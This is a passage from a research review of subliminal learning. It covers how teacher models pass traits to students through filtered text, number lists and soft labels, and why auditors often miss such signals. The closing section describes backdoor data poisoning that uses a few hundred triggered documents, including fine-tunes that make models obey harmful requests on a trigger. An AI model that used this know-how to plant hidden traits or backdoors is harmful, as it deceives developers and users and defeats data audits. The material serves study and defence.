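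Liking for dolphins didn't fall in the control students, which were trained on the same insults from a neutral teacher. It was 34.4%, compared with 31.8% for the model before training. Paraphrasing an insult apparently teaches a model very little about whether to agree with it. The explicit message therefore had almost no effect for the hidden signal to overcome, so the experiment doesn't show that the hidden signal is the stronger of the two. Gisler and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that a task in which the model gives its own opinions might be a harder test.

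### Whether transfer through ordinary text is the same effect

The paraphrasing teacher and its students were the same model. Gisler and colleagues point out that other researchers have passed traits between different models through ordinary text, but that this text still contained some associations with the trait. In that work, a Gemma model gave short answers to everyday questions while expressing a love of Catholicism, the United Kingdom, New York City, Joseph Stalin or Ronald Reagan. The experimenters removed answers that mentioned the favourite, even indirectly, and then any that an AI judge flagged as possibly favouring it. Qwen and OLMo models trained on the remaining answers still became more likely to name the favourite, about as readily as Gemma models did.

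A reader who knew what to look for could still find traces of the trait in the answers. The New York answers recommended public transport as a response to climate change, and the Stalin answers repeatedly used the phrase "forging ahead". Some students came to admire Lenin instead of Stalin, or Eastern Orthodoxy instead of Catholicism. These near misses suggest that the students learned a cluster of related ideas.

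Critics argue that this is subtle generalization rather than subliminal learning. New York is associated with public transport in the real world, so any model trained on human writing has learned the connection, and a different model can both pick it up and detect it. But a connection between certain numbers and owls may exist only in one model's weights. The experimenters reply that the mechanism is the same, since in both cases many small effects favoring the trait add up.

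That reply is probably right about how training works, but the distinction still matters to an auditor who screens the data with a different model. The auditor might find a connection that all models share, but may have no chance of finding one that exists only in the teacher's weights. In informal tests, Claude Opus 4.5 read 1,000 answers from each filtered set along with an explanation of the effect, and identified three of the five favourites. When told only that the data might be poisoned, it identified one of those three. So this kind of influence is easier to detect in ordinary text, but mainly for someone who already suspects it.

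The pairs that LLS selects seem to contain a mixture of kinds of connection, because they still affected students from another model family, but more weakly. Nobody has yet tested which kind the faithful paraphrases contain. Training a student from a different family on them would test this directly.

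## Whether the signal in number lists is spread out or concentrated

Several research groups have tried to find out what in a teacher's number lists carries the trait. One traced it to particular numbers, another to a few positions in each list, and a third to a single direction in the student's activations. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a signal can be diffuse in three different senses:

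- It can be spread across examples, so that thousands of lists each contribute a little.
- It can be spread across the tokens within an example, so that most of the digits in a list contribute.
- It can be spread across directions in the model, so that the student changes in many independent ways at once.

A signal can be confined to a few tokens in each example and still be spread across the whole dataset. This would happen if a teacher's bias changed one digit in each of 10,000 lists. The first section's definition of a diffuse signal is about spread across examples.

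### Numbers linked to animals

Zur and colleagues (2025) proposed that the trait travels through accidental links between tokens, which they call token entanglement. At each step, a language model produces an internal state of a few thousand numbers. It scores every token in its vocabulary, often more than 100,000, by taking the inner product of that state with the token's list of weights. Because there are far more tokens than dimensions, these lists can't all be at right angles to each other. A state that raises the score of "owl" therefore also raises the score of any token whose weights overlap with those for "owl".

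*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* gives 087 as an example of such a token. An owl-loving teacher would write 087 slightly more often, and training a student to write 087 would also make "owl" more likely. If this were the whole explanation, the signal would be concentrated in a few numbers that an auditor could search for.

Most later evidence points the other way. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* reports that Schrodi and colleagues (2026) trained students only on tokens that were not entangled with the trait, and the students still acquired it. It adds that entanglement doesn't explain how the preference generalises. A student that has learned to love cats never names the cat as its least favourite animal, although a higher score for the word "cat" should make that answer more likely too.

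In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) compared possible explanations across families of traits. They trained a separate Qwen student for each of 30 colours, 30 cities, 30 animals and 30 trees, and measured how each teacher's data changed the student's probability of every answer in the family. With two-digit numbers, three measures based on entangled numbers had correlations of only −0.13 to 0.28 with these changes. A measure of how similarly two traits shift the frequencies of all 100 numbers correlated better, at 0.28 to 0.72.

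That comparison puts the entanglement measures at somewhat of a disadvantage, because Qwen splits a two-digit number into two tokens. When the teacher chose from 100 single tokens instead, one of the entanglement measures reached 0.44. This was still lower than the broader measure, which suggests that the trait has small effects on many numbers.

### Positions where teachers disagree

Schrodi and colleagues found the signal in divergence tokens, their term for the positions in a list where teachers with different biases would produce different next tokens. In a hypothetical example, a teacher biased toward owls and one biased toward lions would most likely produce the same digit at nearly every position in a list. If the owl teacher would produce a 7 at one position and the lion teacher a 3, that position is a divergence token.

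The effect disappeared when training skipped these positions, according to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. The student still reads the token at a skipped position but isn't trained to predict it. The signal within a list therefore seems to be concentrated at these positions.

Skipping the positions where teachers disagree removes the clearest evidence of which teacher wrote the list, so the result is less surprising than it may sound. The remaining positions still contain weaker evidence, because two teachers can share the same most likely digit but give it different probabilities, say 60% and 55%. These differences add up across thousands of lists, and a student could in principle learn from them, but in those experiments they were not enough to pass on the trait.

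Divergence tokens can be rare and still appear in many examples. Suppose one digit in 50 is a divergence token and a dataset has 10,000 lists of 30 digits each. The dataset then contains 6,000 divergence tokens, an average of three for every five lists. A filter that removed the 100 most suspicious lists would leave nearly all of these tokens in place.

How concentrated the signal is within a list may also depend on the trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues) varied how randomly the teacher picked its numbers. A preference for cats transferred best when the teacher always wrote its most likely token. A list written this way matches one an unbiased model would write by the same method, up to the first position where their top choices differ. A preference for eagles transferred better when the teacher sampled more randomly. The researchers suggest that a teacher's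 preference may sometimes be split between several digits, and that always writing the top choice would hide this.

### One direction in the student

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues asked what changes inside the student. They recorded a model's internal activations h on prompts x that asked for numbers, and computed two average differences:

v_teacher = mean of [h(trait prompt, x) − h(neutral prompt, x)]

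v_student = mean of [h_student(neutral prompt, x) − h(neutral prompt, x)]

Here h without a subscript belongs to the untrained model. The first vector is the shift from the trait's system prompt, and the second is the shift from training. If the student learns to behave as if it had the system prompt, the two should point the same way. The cosine between them rose steadily over the first 1,000 training steps, but it stayed near 0.1 for students trained on lists from a neutral teacher.

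The researchers then tested whether these vectors cause the transfer. Adding v_student to the untrained model made it express the trait without any training. Undoing the student's change along v_student removed more than half of its trait-related behaviour. Removing v_teacher while the teacher wrote its lists eliminated nearly all of the transfer, even though the system prompt was still there. Adding v_teacher to a model with no such prompt produced lists that passed on the trait.

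This account also explains why some traits don't transfer. For each of 16 animals, the researchers measured how strongly v_teacher could make an untrained Qwen model prefer the animal and how strongly a student acquired that preference. The correlation was 0.75. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, the vector had no effect on the untrained model, and the students didn't acquire the preference. Students even learned random vectors, but their behaviour didn't shift toward any trait. The lists apparently transmit a direction, which produces a trait only if it already corresponds to one in the model.

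The correlation may simply reflect how strongly each teacher preferred the animal. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found a similar correlation in Pythia, a family of small open models, but could no longer detect it after controlling for the strength of that preference. Their teachers got the preference from fine-tuning rather than from a system prompt, so the two results may not be directly comparable.

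A signal spread over thousands of lists could still produce a single direction in the student. Blank and colleagues found that the training gradient on cat lists has a small but consistent component along v_teacher. They propose that plain gradient descent fails because a small fraction of the adapter's weights have very large gradients, which outweigh this component. Adam scales down the updates to those weights, so the small component can build up.

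### Changes that one direction misses

Hadley and Gultepe, in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found a different result for teachers with a system prompt. They compared these teachers' students with students of steered teachers, which were biased by adding an animal vector to one layer. The steered teacher's student developed a matching vector, most clearly at the same layer. The prompted teacher's student developed no matching vector at any layer, although it acquired the preference about as well or better. Training a single vector directly on the prompted teacher's lists also failed.

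The two groups may have been looking for different vectors. Hadley and Gultepe built their vector from requests such as "Tell me about cats", while Blank and colleagues measured the effect of the system prompt itself. A student could imitate the prompt's effect without having activations like those of a model that is about to describe a cat. But this difference wouldn't explain why the attempt to train a vector failed.

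Blank and colleagues don't claim that one vector explains the whole effect. In Qwen, adding v_student didn't fully reproduce the preference for cats, and removing it didn't fully eliminate the preference. The results were also less clear after ten passes over the data than after two.

One direction also captures less of a skill than of a preference. Dubiński and colleagues trained steering vectors directly on two skills that students had picked up from unrelated data. One skill took a number as input, and training used only whole numbers. The vector did about as well as the student on whole numbers but much worse on the values between them. For letter counting, the vector did better than one student but worse than the one whose training changed only the attention layers. A preference for cats may therefore need little more than one direction, while a skill needs changes that depend on the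 input.

### The dispute over LoRA

Nief and colleagues argue that the whole effect is an artifact of LoRA. When they used the same learning rate for every adapter rank, transfer in Qwen peaked at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles, owls and wolves. It disappeared with full fine-tuning. Transfer also depended on the system prompt, which changed the highest rate at which the student named a wolf across eight adapter ranks.

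| System prompt in training | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with no prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | 50.4% | 13.1% | 19.9% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | 1.0% | 13.3% | 97.9% |
| None | 2.6% | 19.9% | 19.1% |

The trait clearly transferred only when the test prompt matched the training prompt. When the prompts differed, the results barely depended on the training prompt, so they probably reflect how often Qwen names wolves under each test prompt even without this training. Replacing "Qwen" with "Claude" in both training and testing raised the peak from 50.4% to 75.8%.

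The researchers then switched the adapter on and off at individual tokens while the student was answering. Most of the preference for cats or eagles remained when the adapter was active only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt, and almost none remained when it was active everywhere else. Without a system prompt, the preference depended instead on the adapter being active at the chat-template tokens, which mark where each turn begins and ends. Training without a chat template eliminated the effect.

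Nief and colleagues show where the student's learned change acts, but not where the signal lies in the data. The word "Qwen" is part of the prompt and carries no information about wolves. The change plausibly acts there because the prompt is the same in every example, so small pushes from thousands of different lists can add up at those tokens. The experiment also supports the idea of a single direction, since the strongest component of the adapter's change alone recovered most of the effect at ranks below 64.

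The effect can occur without LoRA, contrary to an earlier claim. Tang and colleagues transferred a preference in Pythia-160M using full fine-tuning with plain gradient descent. Gradient descent needed a much higher learning rate than Adam, which may be why other attempts failed. But Pythia-160M is tiny by current standards, and though longer training can strengthen transfer in this model, it also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text.

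Qwen at seven billion parameters provides similar evidence. Feng and colleagues had already shown that the peak at intermediate ranks disappears when each rank gets a suitable learning rate. An earlier experiment by members of their group examined how much data each rank needs. With 10,000 lists, low ranks acquired the trait, but rank 256 and full fine-tuning didn't at any learning rate. With 250,000, every rank did, and full fine-tuning approached the same level as the number of lists grew toward a million.

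That experiment also suggests a reason to distrust some negative results. In one full fine-tuning run, the probability of answering "cat" rose smoothly from the start, but almost none of the sampled answers named a cat for about the first 1,000 steps. The sampling method excluded unlikely words, so a test that only counted sampled answers would have missed this early rise.

The transfer doesn't require LoRA, but it needs far less data with a low-rank adapter. A separate limitation is that the transfer still depends on the prompt in both sets of experiments.

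### Fresh lists and repeated lists

The group also tested whether the higher ranks needed more data or just more training. Forty passes over 10,000 lists helped the student learn the trait, but less than two passes over 25,800 did, even though the forty passes included nearly eight times as many lists, counting repeats. This is good evidence that the signal is spread across examples, because if a few strong examples carried it, repeating them would have worked just as well.

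Chen, Ding and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026). They use a setup from *Subliminal Steering* (Morgulis and Hewitt, 2026), in which a teacher with a known steering vector writes number lists. The student's weights stay frozen and it learns only a single vector, so the researchers can measure exactly how much of the teacher's vector it recovers.

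Some students trained on the numbers the teacher wrote, and others trained on soft labels. At the start of training, the two methods pushed the student in almost the same direction, which was only loosely aligned with the teacher's vector. After many steps, the soft-label students recovered that vector almost exactly from a few hundred lists, while students trained on the written numbers fell well short even with tens of thousands.

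Let Δ_T be the teacher's vector and Δ_S the student's. When the student trains on written numbers, each step moves it in approximately the direction

F(Δ_T − Δ_S) − ξ

where F, the Fisher matrix, describes how strongly each direction of the vector affects the probabilities of the numbers. The error ξ is the sampling noise in the written numbers. With N tokens of training data, its variance is about F/N. With soft labels, ξ is zero.

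A direction that affects the numbers with strength λ recovers slowly if λ is small. With a learning rate of η, the recovered fraction after k steps is

1 − (1 − ηλ)^k

After 500 steps, that is about 99% if ηλ is 0.01, but only about 5% if ηλ is 0.0001. The student therefore has to train for a long time to recover the weak directions. However, this also lets in the sampling error. If training continues to the end, the formulas imply an error in each direction with a variance of

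1 / (Nλ)

A direction that affects the numbers a hundredth as strongly therefore needs a hundred times as much data for the same accuracy. Repeating the old lists doesn't help, because ξ stays the same. New samples reduce ξ, even if they come from the same prompts. Chen and colleagues found that having the teacher answer the same prompts again worked as well as adding new prompts.

In this setup, a few hundred lists contain enough positions to identify the trait if the student has access to the teacher's probabilities. Identifying it from the written numbers alone takes far more lists, so the signal in those numbers is spread across many examples. The setup can't show whether a trait needs several directions, because it allows only one. Divergence tokens could also explain why fresh lists help, since each new list can contain new positions where the teachers differ.

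### Number frequencies and number order

Tang and colleagues tested whether a teacher's number frequencies alone can pass its bias to a student. They took the first number from each of 10,000 lists by a biased teacher and counted how often each number occurred. Then they replaced every number in an unbiased model's lists with one drawn at random in proportion to those counts. The new lists had roughly the teacher's number frequencies, but no number depended on the prompt or on the numbers before it.

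In Pythia, these artificial lists kept 40% to 92% of the transfer across four animals and three versions of the model. In four one-billion-parameter versions of OLMo, they kept only 5% to 36% of a preference for elephants. Earlier shuffling experiments with GPT-4.1 nano, Qwen and Gemma had suggested that the signal depended on order instead.

Whether the signal is spread out or concentrated seems to depend on the model. In Pythia, much of the signal is spread across examples and tokens, since a frequency is a property of the whole dataset and the artificial lists have no special positions. The experiment replaced all the frequencies together, however, so the signal could still come mostly from a few favoured numbers. In the larger chat models, the context in which a number appears matters more, which fits the evidence for divergence tokens better.

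The balance can change during pretraining. For a dog preference in Pythia, the artificial lists kept 62% of the transfer with the final model, but nearly all of it with two versions saved earlier. The share kept depended mainly on which version was the teacher and hardly at all on which was the student.

Tang and colleagues also found transfer between models with different starting weights, which had rarely appeared in earlier number-list experiments. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students ended up with a higher probability for the target animal than every control student. When the models differed in both starting weights and the order of their training data, 19% did, though chance would rarely produce more than about 2%. Among these students, the median gain was 35.3 percentage points for the same model and 0.8 for different ones. Shared starting weights therefore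 make a large difference but aren't strictly necessary for transfer.

A model's ability to pass on a trait is also separate from its ability to pick one up. One version of Pythia-160M from partway through pretraining produced lists that had more effect on later versions than on itself. Testing a dataset by training one small model on it could therefore show no effect, even though another model trained on the same data would acquire the trait.

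### Related traits that gain more than the teacher's own

Most experiments test only whether the student acquired its teacher's trait. Zhao and Zhong checked 30 answers for every student, across 30 combinations of model, type of data, trait family and training method. In 678 of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's trait. In 508 cases, a closely related trait, such as another shade of the same colour, gained more than the teacher's.

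The teacher's trait still gained the most in 222 cases, compared with about 30 expected if all 30 answers were equally likely to do so. But the lists often convey the general area of the trait better than the trait itself. Nief and colleagues noticed this too, when students of wolf-loving teachers often named the wolverine as their favourite animal.

In the clearest example, the teacher model strongly preferred vermilion. By step 50 of training, the student's probabilities for red, crimson, scarlet and vermilion had all risen by similar amounts. By the end, red was more than 50,000 times as likely as in a control student and scarlet about 500 times as likely, but vermilion was only 17% more likely. An experimenter who tested only for vermilion would have concluded that almost nothing had transferred.

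In Zhao and Zhong's experiments, the best predictor of which answers would gain was the effect of adding the teacher's prompt vector to an untrained model, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.81. This agrees with Blank and colleagues' account, though it is only a correlation. Zhao and Zhong also calculated the effective rank of the table of 30 colour teachers and 30 answers, which is roughly the number of independent patterns in it. Early in training it was 1.09, because nearly every student was changing in the same way, mostly by moving away from blue, the model's usual favourite. By the end it had risen to 4.74. Thirty colour preferences produced about five distinct patterns of change, so different traits seem to share a small number of directions.

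## Distilled datasets and soft labels

Chen and colleagues found that students needed far fewer number lists to recover a teacher's vector from soft labels than from the written numbers. Soft labels can also reveal a teacher's answers to questions that appear nowhere in the student's data. Most of the evidence comes from small networks and image classifiers, where researchers can control what the teacher learns.

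### Two meanings of distillation

In knowledge distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher's outputs, as in the number-list experiments. Developers usually do this to get a smaller model that performs nearly as well. In dataset distillation, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2018, an algorithm compresses a large dataset into a small set of synthetic examples that can still train a model well. Behrens and Zdeborová note in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data* (2025) that these examples often look unlike real data and are hard to interpret.

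The two meanings overlap because many methods of dataset distillation attach a teacher's soft labels to the examples. These labels may account for most of the methods' performance. *Rethinking Dataset Distillation* (Dey, Sahdev and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that randomly chosen images do about as well as leading methods when the student trains on soft labels. With hard labels, which give a single answer, well-chosen subsets consistently beat random ones. Soft labels can also introduce bias. For datasets with rare classes, *Rectifying Soft-Label Entangled Bias in Long-Tailed Dataset Distillation* traces this bias to both the distillation model and the synthetic images.

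### What a soft label contains

A hard label for a picture might be "cat". A soft label gives the teacher model's probability for every class, such as 90% cat, 9% dog and 1% truck. With 100 classes, a hard label carries at most about 6.6 bits, while a soft label contains 99 independent numbers.

The teacher first gives each class k a raw score z_k, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

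p_k = exp(z_k / τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j / τ)

The constant τ is called the temperature. Suppose the scores are 5, 2 and 0. At τ = 1, the probabilities are about 94.6%, 4.7% and 0.6%. At τ = 10, they are 42.6%, 31.6% and 25.8%, so the teacher's scores for the wrong answers affect the student much more. At τ = 0.1, the first class gets practically 100%, and the soft label is no better than a hard one. A very high temperature also destroys the information, because every label becomes nearly uniform.

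### Recovering answers the student never saw

Behrens and Zdeborová tested whether soft labels can leak facts that a teacher has only memorised. They gave random inputs random labels, so there was no pattern to learn, and trained a teacher until it memorised them. They then trained a student on the teacher's soft labels for part of this data and tested it on the rest. A student trained only on hard labels can do no better than chance on the rest, so any accuracy above that must come from the soft labels.

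| Data | Share the student saw | Accuracy on the rest | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points in a plane, 3 classes | 60% | about 50% | about 30% with hard labels |
| Points in a plane, 20 classes | 60% | about 66% | about 6% with hard labels |
| Number sequences, 1,000 classes | 20% | 21.3% | 0.1% by guessing |
| Number sequences, 1,000 classes | 50% | 52.4% | 0.1% by guessing |
| Number sequences, 1,000 classes | 80% | 65.2% | 0.1% by guessing |

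The number sequences are the closest to language. The teacher and student were both copies of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and the teacher learned a randomly assigned class for each of 6,000 sequences of three random numbers. *Knowledge Distillation for Random Data* (Behrens, 2025) had found a similar leak in small networks, including when the student learned from the similarities between the teacher's internal representations.

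### When the labels determine the teacher

In the simplest case, a student can recover all of its teacher's weights from as many soft labels as there are weights. Suppose the teacher sorts inputs into two classes by the sign of a score w · x, where x is a list of d numbers and w is the teacher's list of d weights. A soft label gives the student the score itself, so each one provides a linear equation with d unknowns. If the teacher memorised n examples and the student sees a fraction q of them, the student can solve for the weights once qn is at least d.

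The teacher also has to be able to memorise the data. By a 1965 theorem of Cover's, a linear classifier can fit random labels only up to about n = 2d. A student can therefore recover everything the teacher memorised if

1/q ≤ n/d ≤ 2

For example, suppose d is 1,600, n is 2,400, and the student sees 80% of the data. It has 1,920 equations for 1,600 unknowns, so it recovers the teacher's weights and answers the other 480 examples correctly. None of the 1,920 labels reveals any of those answers on its own. In Behrens and Zdeborová's experiments with these values of d and q, accuracy on unseen examples passed 99% once n/d reached about 1.26, close to the predicted 1.25. Below that point, the student recovered only part of what the teacher had memorised. By the formula, full recovery is impossible if the student sees less than half the data.

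Accuracy changed less smoothly in networks with a hidden layer. With 100,000 examples in 100 classes, a student's accuracy on its training data fell as it was given a larger share of the examples, then jumped to 100% on both seen and unseen examples. Behrens and Zdeborová suggest that such a student first memorises the soft labels and matches the teacher's whole function only when it has enough of them.

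They also tested where the information lies. In a case where the student would otherwise have matched the teacher, setting only the smallest of the 100 values in each label to zero made the student much worse. When they removed every training example of one class, accuracy on unseen examples of that class stayed high. It fell sharply when they instead kept those examples and erased that class's values from the labels of all the other classes. Cloud and colleagues mention a similar, older result by Hinton and colleagues, whose student learned to recognise the digit 3 from a teacher's outputs on other digits. Deleting every example about a subject therefore doesn't always remove the dataset's information about it.

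The temperature τ affects what passes to the student. In another test, small transformers learned addition modulo 113 (adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 113). Some teachers had memorised their 3,830 sums but had not yet learned the rule. At τ = 10, their students recovered sums that the teachers had memorised but they themselves had never seen, in some cases all of them, but did no better than the teachers on new sums. At τ = 0.1, the students' results no longer depended on the teachers, and with enough data the students learned the rule that the teachers had missed.

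All this data was artificial, and the GPT-2 students never reached 100%. It is still unknown how much a large model's soft labels reveal about real memorised text, though the ICLR 2026 version of *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data* raises the concern that such leaks could expose private information.

### Digits learned from random noise

Cloud and colleagues also demonstrated subliminal learning in a classifier of handwritten digits. Kitkana and Arora repeated the experiment with a network that had 13 outputs, ten for the digits and three with no meaning. The teacher trained on real digits using only the ten digit outputs. The other three changed as well, because all 13 depend on the same hidden layers. The student began with the same starting weights as the teacher and learned to match the three meaningless outputs on 60,000 images of random noise. It never trained on images of digits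 or on the digit outputs.

The student could nevertheless classify real digits. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* reports that its accuracy in Cloud and colleagues' experiment was over 50%, compared with about 10% for guessing. Kitkana and Arora's students averaged 55.3% over 100 runs, ranging from 26% to 76%.

Li and colleagues ran a version that controlled for the starting weights. A student that shared the teacher's starting weights scored 75.16%, one with different starting weights scored 9.52%, and an untrained one scored 8.37%. A student in which only the hidden layer could change scored 73.11%, so nearly all the transfer happens in that layer.

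The starting weights matter so much because the student's training never changes the weights that connect its hidden layer to the digit outputs, so these keep their starting values. The teacher's hidden layer developed together with digit weights that began at the same values. If the student starts with different weights, its digit outputs depend on the hidden layer in an unrelated way, and matching the teacher's meaningless outputs doesn't help it classify digits. The theorem on subliminal learning also assumes shared starting weights.

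The student in the linear case above didn't need a shared start, because it had enough equations to determine the teacher completely. In Kitkana and Arora's setup, three probabilities that sum to 1 give two independent numbers per image, or 120,000 in all, for a network with about 270,000 weights. Many different students could match those numbers, and the shared start helps to select one that resembles the teacher.

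In Li and colleagues' experiments, accuracy rose steeply as they increased the number of meaningless outputs, then levelled off between five and ten. Random noise worked better than real digit images, while images with a single constant value or shuffled pixels worked worse than both. Li and colleagues attribute this to how wide a range of the network the inputs activate. They found a similar order when they trained a Qwen student on responses from a teacher biased towards cats. The student named the cat in 90.8% of its answers after training on responses to random-number prompts, 63.1% after gibberish prompts and 34.3% after medical questions, compared with about 3% for an unbiased model.

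The digit experiment shows that the effect isn't limited to language, but the mechanism may differ. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* reports that digit students learned with plain gradient descent and no LoRA, a combination that had failed for number lists. Training only the network's bias terms, which amounts to adding a fixed vector at each layer, left accuracy near 10%. The single direction that explains much of an animal preference therefore doesn't explain how a student learns to tell ten digits apart.

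### Images whose labels look wrong

An earlier experiment had shown that image classifiers can learn from features that people can't see. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) studied adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes that make a classifier give the wrong answer. They proposed that these changes often alter features that are useful for classification but that people can't perceive.

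Their definitions make this precise for two classes, with a label y of +1 or −1. A feature f assigns a number to each image x. It is useful if it correlates with the label:

E[y · f(x)] > 0

Here E stands for the average over the data. The feature is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst small change δ that an attacker could make to each image:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

A useful feature that fails this second test is a non-robust feature.

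Ilyas and colleagues tested whether such features are enough to learn from. They took a normal image, such as one of a dog, and changed the pixels slightly until an ordinary classifier assigned it to a different, chosen class, such as "cat". They stored the image with that label, though to a person it still showed a dog. They then trained a new classifier on a whole dataset of such images and tested it on normal, correctly labelled ones.

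| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with randomly chosen labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with labels changed by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed rule is the harder test because, if every dog is labeled "cat", a classifier that relies on what people can see will call normal dogs cats. The 43.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10's ten classes means that the invisible features often outweighed the visible ones.

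These features are hard for people to see, but they are strong enough that an ordinary classifier could identify the intended class from each image alone. A filter built on that classifier would flag nothing because its predictions would match the labels, while a person would reject almost the entire dataset.

### The published replies

*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019), one of several replies published in the online journal *Distill* in August 2019, checked whether faint traces of visible features could explain the results. With random labels, these traces explained part of the accuracy, since a linear model that used only robust features scored 23.5% on normal CIFAR-10 images. With the fixed rule, the same method scored 6.81%, worse than guessing. The fixed-rule result is therefore the better evidence for imperceptible features.

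Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built changes that fooled one classifier but not ten others trained for the same task. They almost never fooled newly trained classifiers. When Nakkiran repeated the fixed-rule experiment with these changes, the new classifier scored 2.5% to 2.8% on correct labels, compared with 23.7% to 33.2% for the usual kind of change. It had learned to match the visible features to the wrong labels.

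The result resembles the way number lists failed to affect students from another model family, since the other models learned nothing useful from a pattern that only one model responds to. But Nakkiran didn't report results for a student with the attacked classifier's starting weights, which might have learned more.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, argued that the experiment is a form of knowledge distillation and works even without altering the images. Wallace trained a classifier briefly, had it label the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained on these images with their wrong labels classified 49.7% of normal test images correctly. In a second test, a digit classifier labelled pictures of clothing, so a dress might be labelled an 8. A new network trained on the clothing pictures and their digit labels scored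 91.04% on real digits.

Both of Wallace's students started from new random weights and were trained only on hard labels. Thousands of these single answers can therefore convey much of what a teacher has learned, if the student can use the same features.

In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) agreed that some adversarial examples are mere bugs and said they had never claimed otherwise. (A later paper, *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), treats these "adversarial bugs" as a separate category.) They interpreted Wallace's results as further support for their view. If a mediocre classifier calls a horse on green grass a frog, the label is wrong, but the next classifier still learns from it that green backgrounds go with frogs. They added that Nakkiran's dataset is evidence against the idea that any labels consistent with a model are enough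 to copy it.

### From soft labels to preference labels

A chosen-or-rejected label carries one bit, far less information than a soft label. Behrens and Zdeborová's exact recovery depends on the precise values in the labels, so a few thousand preference pairs shouldn't reveal a judge's views in the same way. Wallace's results suggest that enough hard labels can still convey a good deal of information, and preference datasets often contain tens of thousands. This would work only for features that both the judge and the student use, which plausibly include length, formatting and tone.

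How developers store the judgements could make a difference. Suppose a judge scores responses by adding up d features with fixed weights and follows the Bradley–Terry model from the first section. If the dataset records the judge's exact probability p of preferring response A to response B, then

r(A) − r(B) = log(p / (1 − p))

Each pair now gives a linear equation for the judge's weights, and d sufficiently different pairs determine them all. A binary label gives only noisy evidence of the sign of the difference. In the first section's example, it took about 2,500 pairs to distinguish a 52% lean from chance, but the lean can be read directly from a recorded probability of 52%. Real judges aren't this simple, and Behrens and Zdeborová didn't test preference data, but a model would probably pick up a judge's bias from fewer pairs if it were trained on the judge's probabilities instead of its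 choices.

A preference pair contains responses as well as a label, and if a model wrote the responses, every token carries some information about that model. This fits the finding in *Preference Leakage* that student models pick up more from a related model's answers than from its choices.

The image experiments don't carry over to text as directly, because changing a word makes a visible difference, unlike a slight change to a pixel. LLS avoids this problem by selecting existing responses instead of altering them. As with Ilyas and colleagues' images, the resulting dataset contains features that affect models but that people overlook.

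Unlike a faintly contaminated dataset, a distilled one may contain very few examples, each of which matters a great deal. Ye and colleagues' sets of about 150 examples are the nearest equivalents among the language datasets described earlier. In the linear case above, removing 400 of the 1,920 soft labels would leave the student with too few equations to recover the teacher exactly. By contrast, removing a random fifth of the made-up dataset of 10,000 faint pairs would weaken the total push by a fifth and leave its average direction unchanged.

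## A few marked examples against many faint ones in data poisoning

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of training data, and some experiments with it succeed using a few hundred examples in an enormous amount of ordinary text. These experiments are the best evidence against what the made-up dataset in the first section suggested, that many faint examples have more effect than a few salient ones. That dataset had 10,000 faint pairs and 20 salient ones.

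### 250 documents among 260 billion tokens

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The main runs used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the larger models trained on far more data. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set. These documents planted a backdoor that made the model write gibberish after a particular trigger phrase but left its behavior otherwise normal.

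The test compared the perplexity of the models' text with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and the researchers counted a backdoor as working if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. The increase passed 200 in models of every size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100.

Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If the poisoned share decided the outcome, the largest model would have needed more than 20 times as many documents as the smallest.

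Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues taught Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests that came with a trigger, using datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples. A formula they fitted to the results implies that an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 and about 34 in a set of 100,000. They warn that other formulas could fit as well. In another test, with datasets in the same size range, GPT-3.5 Turbo needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to switch into German after a trigger more than 80% of the time.

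These behaviours are narrow, and more complex ones might need more data. The researchers also didn't show that a backdoor from pretraining survives the later training that turns a large model into an assistant.

### Why a rare trigger needs so few examples

A language model learns what tends to follow a given text. Suppose 100 million clean documents are mixed with 250 poisoned ones, in which gibberish follows a trigger phrase. If the phrase appears nowhere else, gibberish follows it every time, and adding another 100 million clean documents without the phrase wouldn't change that. If the phrase also appears in 10,000 clean documents, gibberish follows it only 2.4% of the time. With no trigger to set them apart, the poisoned documents are just 0.00025% of the data.

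If we picture training examples as arrows, the clean documents have almost no component in the trigger's direction, so they cancel little of the 250 poisoned arrows' sum. The statistical theory in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) supports this by showing that a backdoor works better the further its triggered inputs lie from the clean data. At a given distance, it works best in the direction where clean data thins out fastest.

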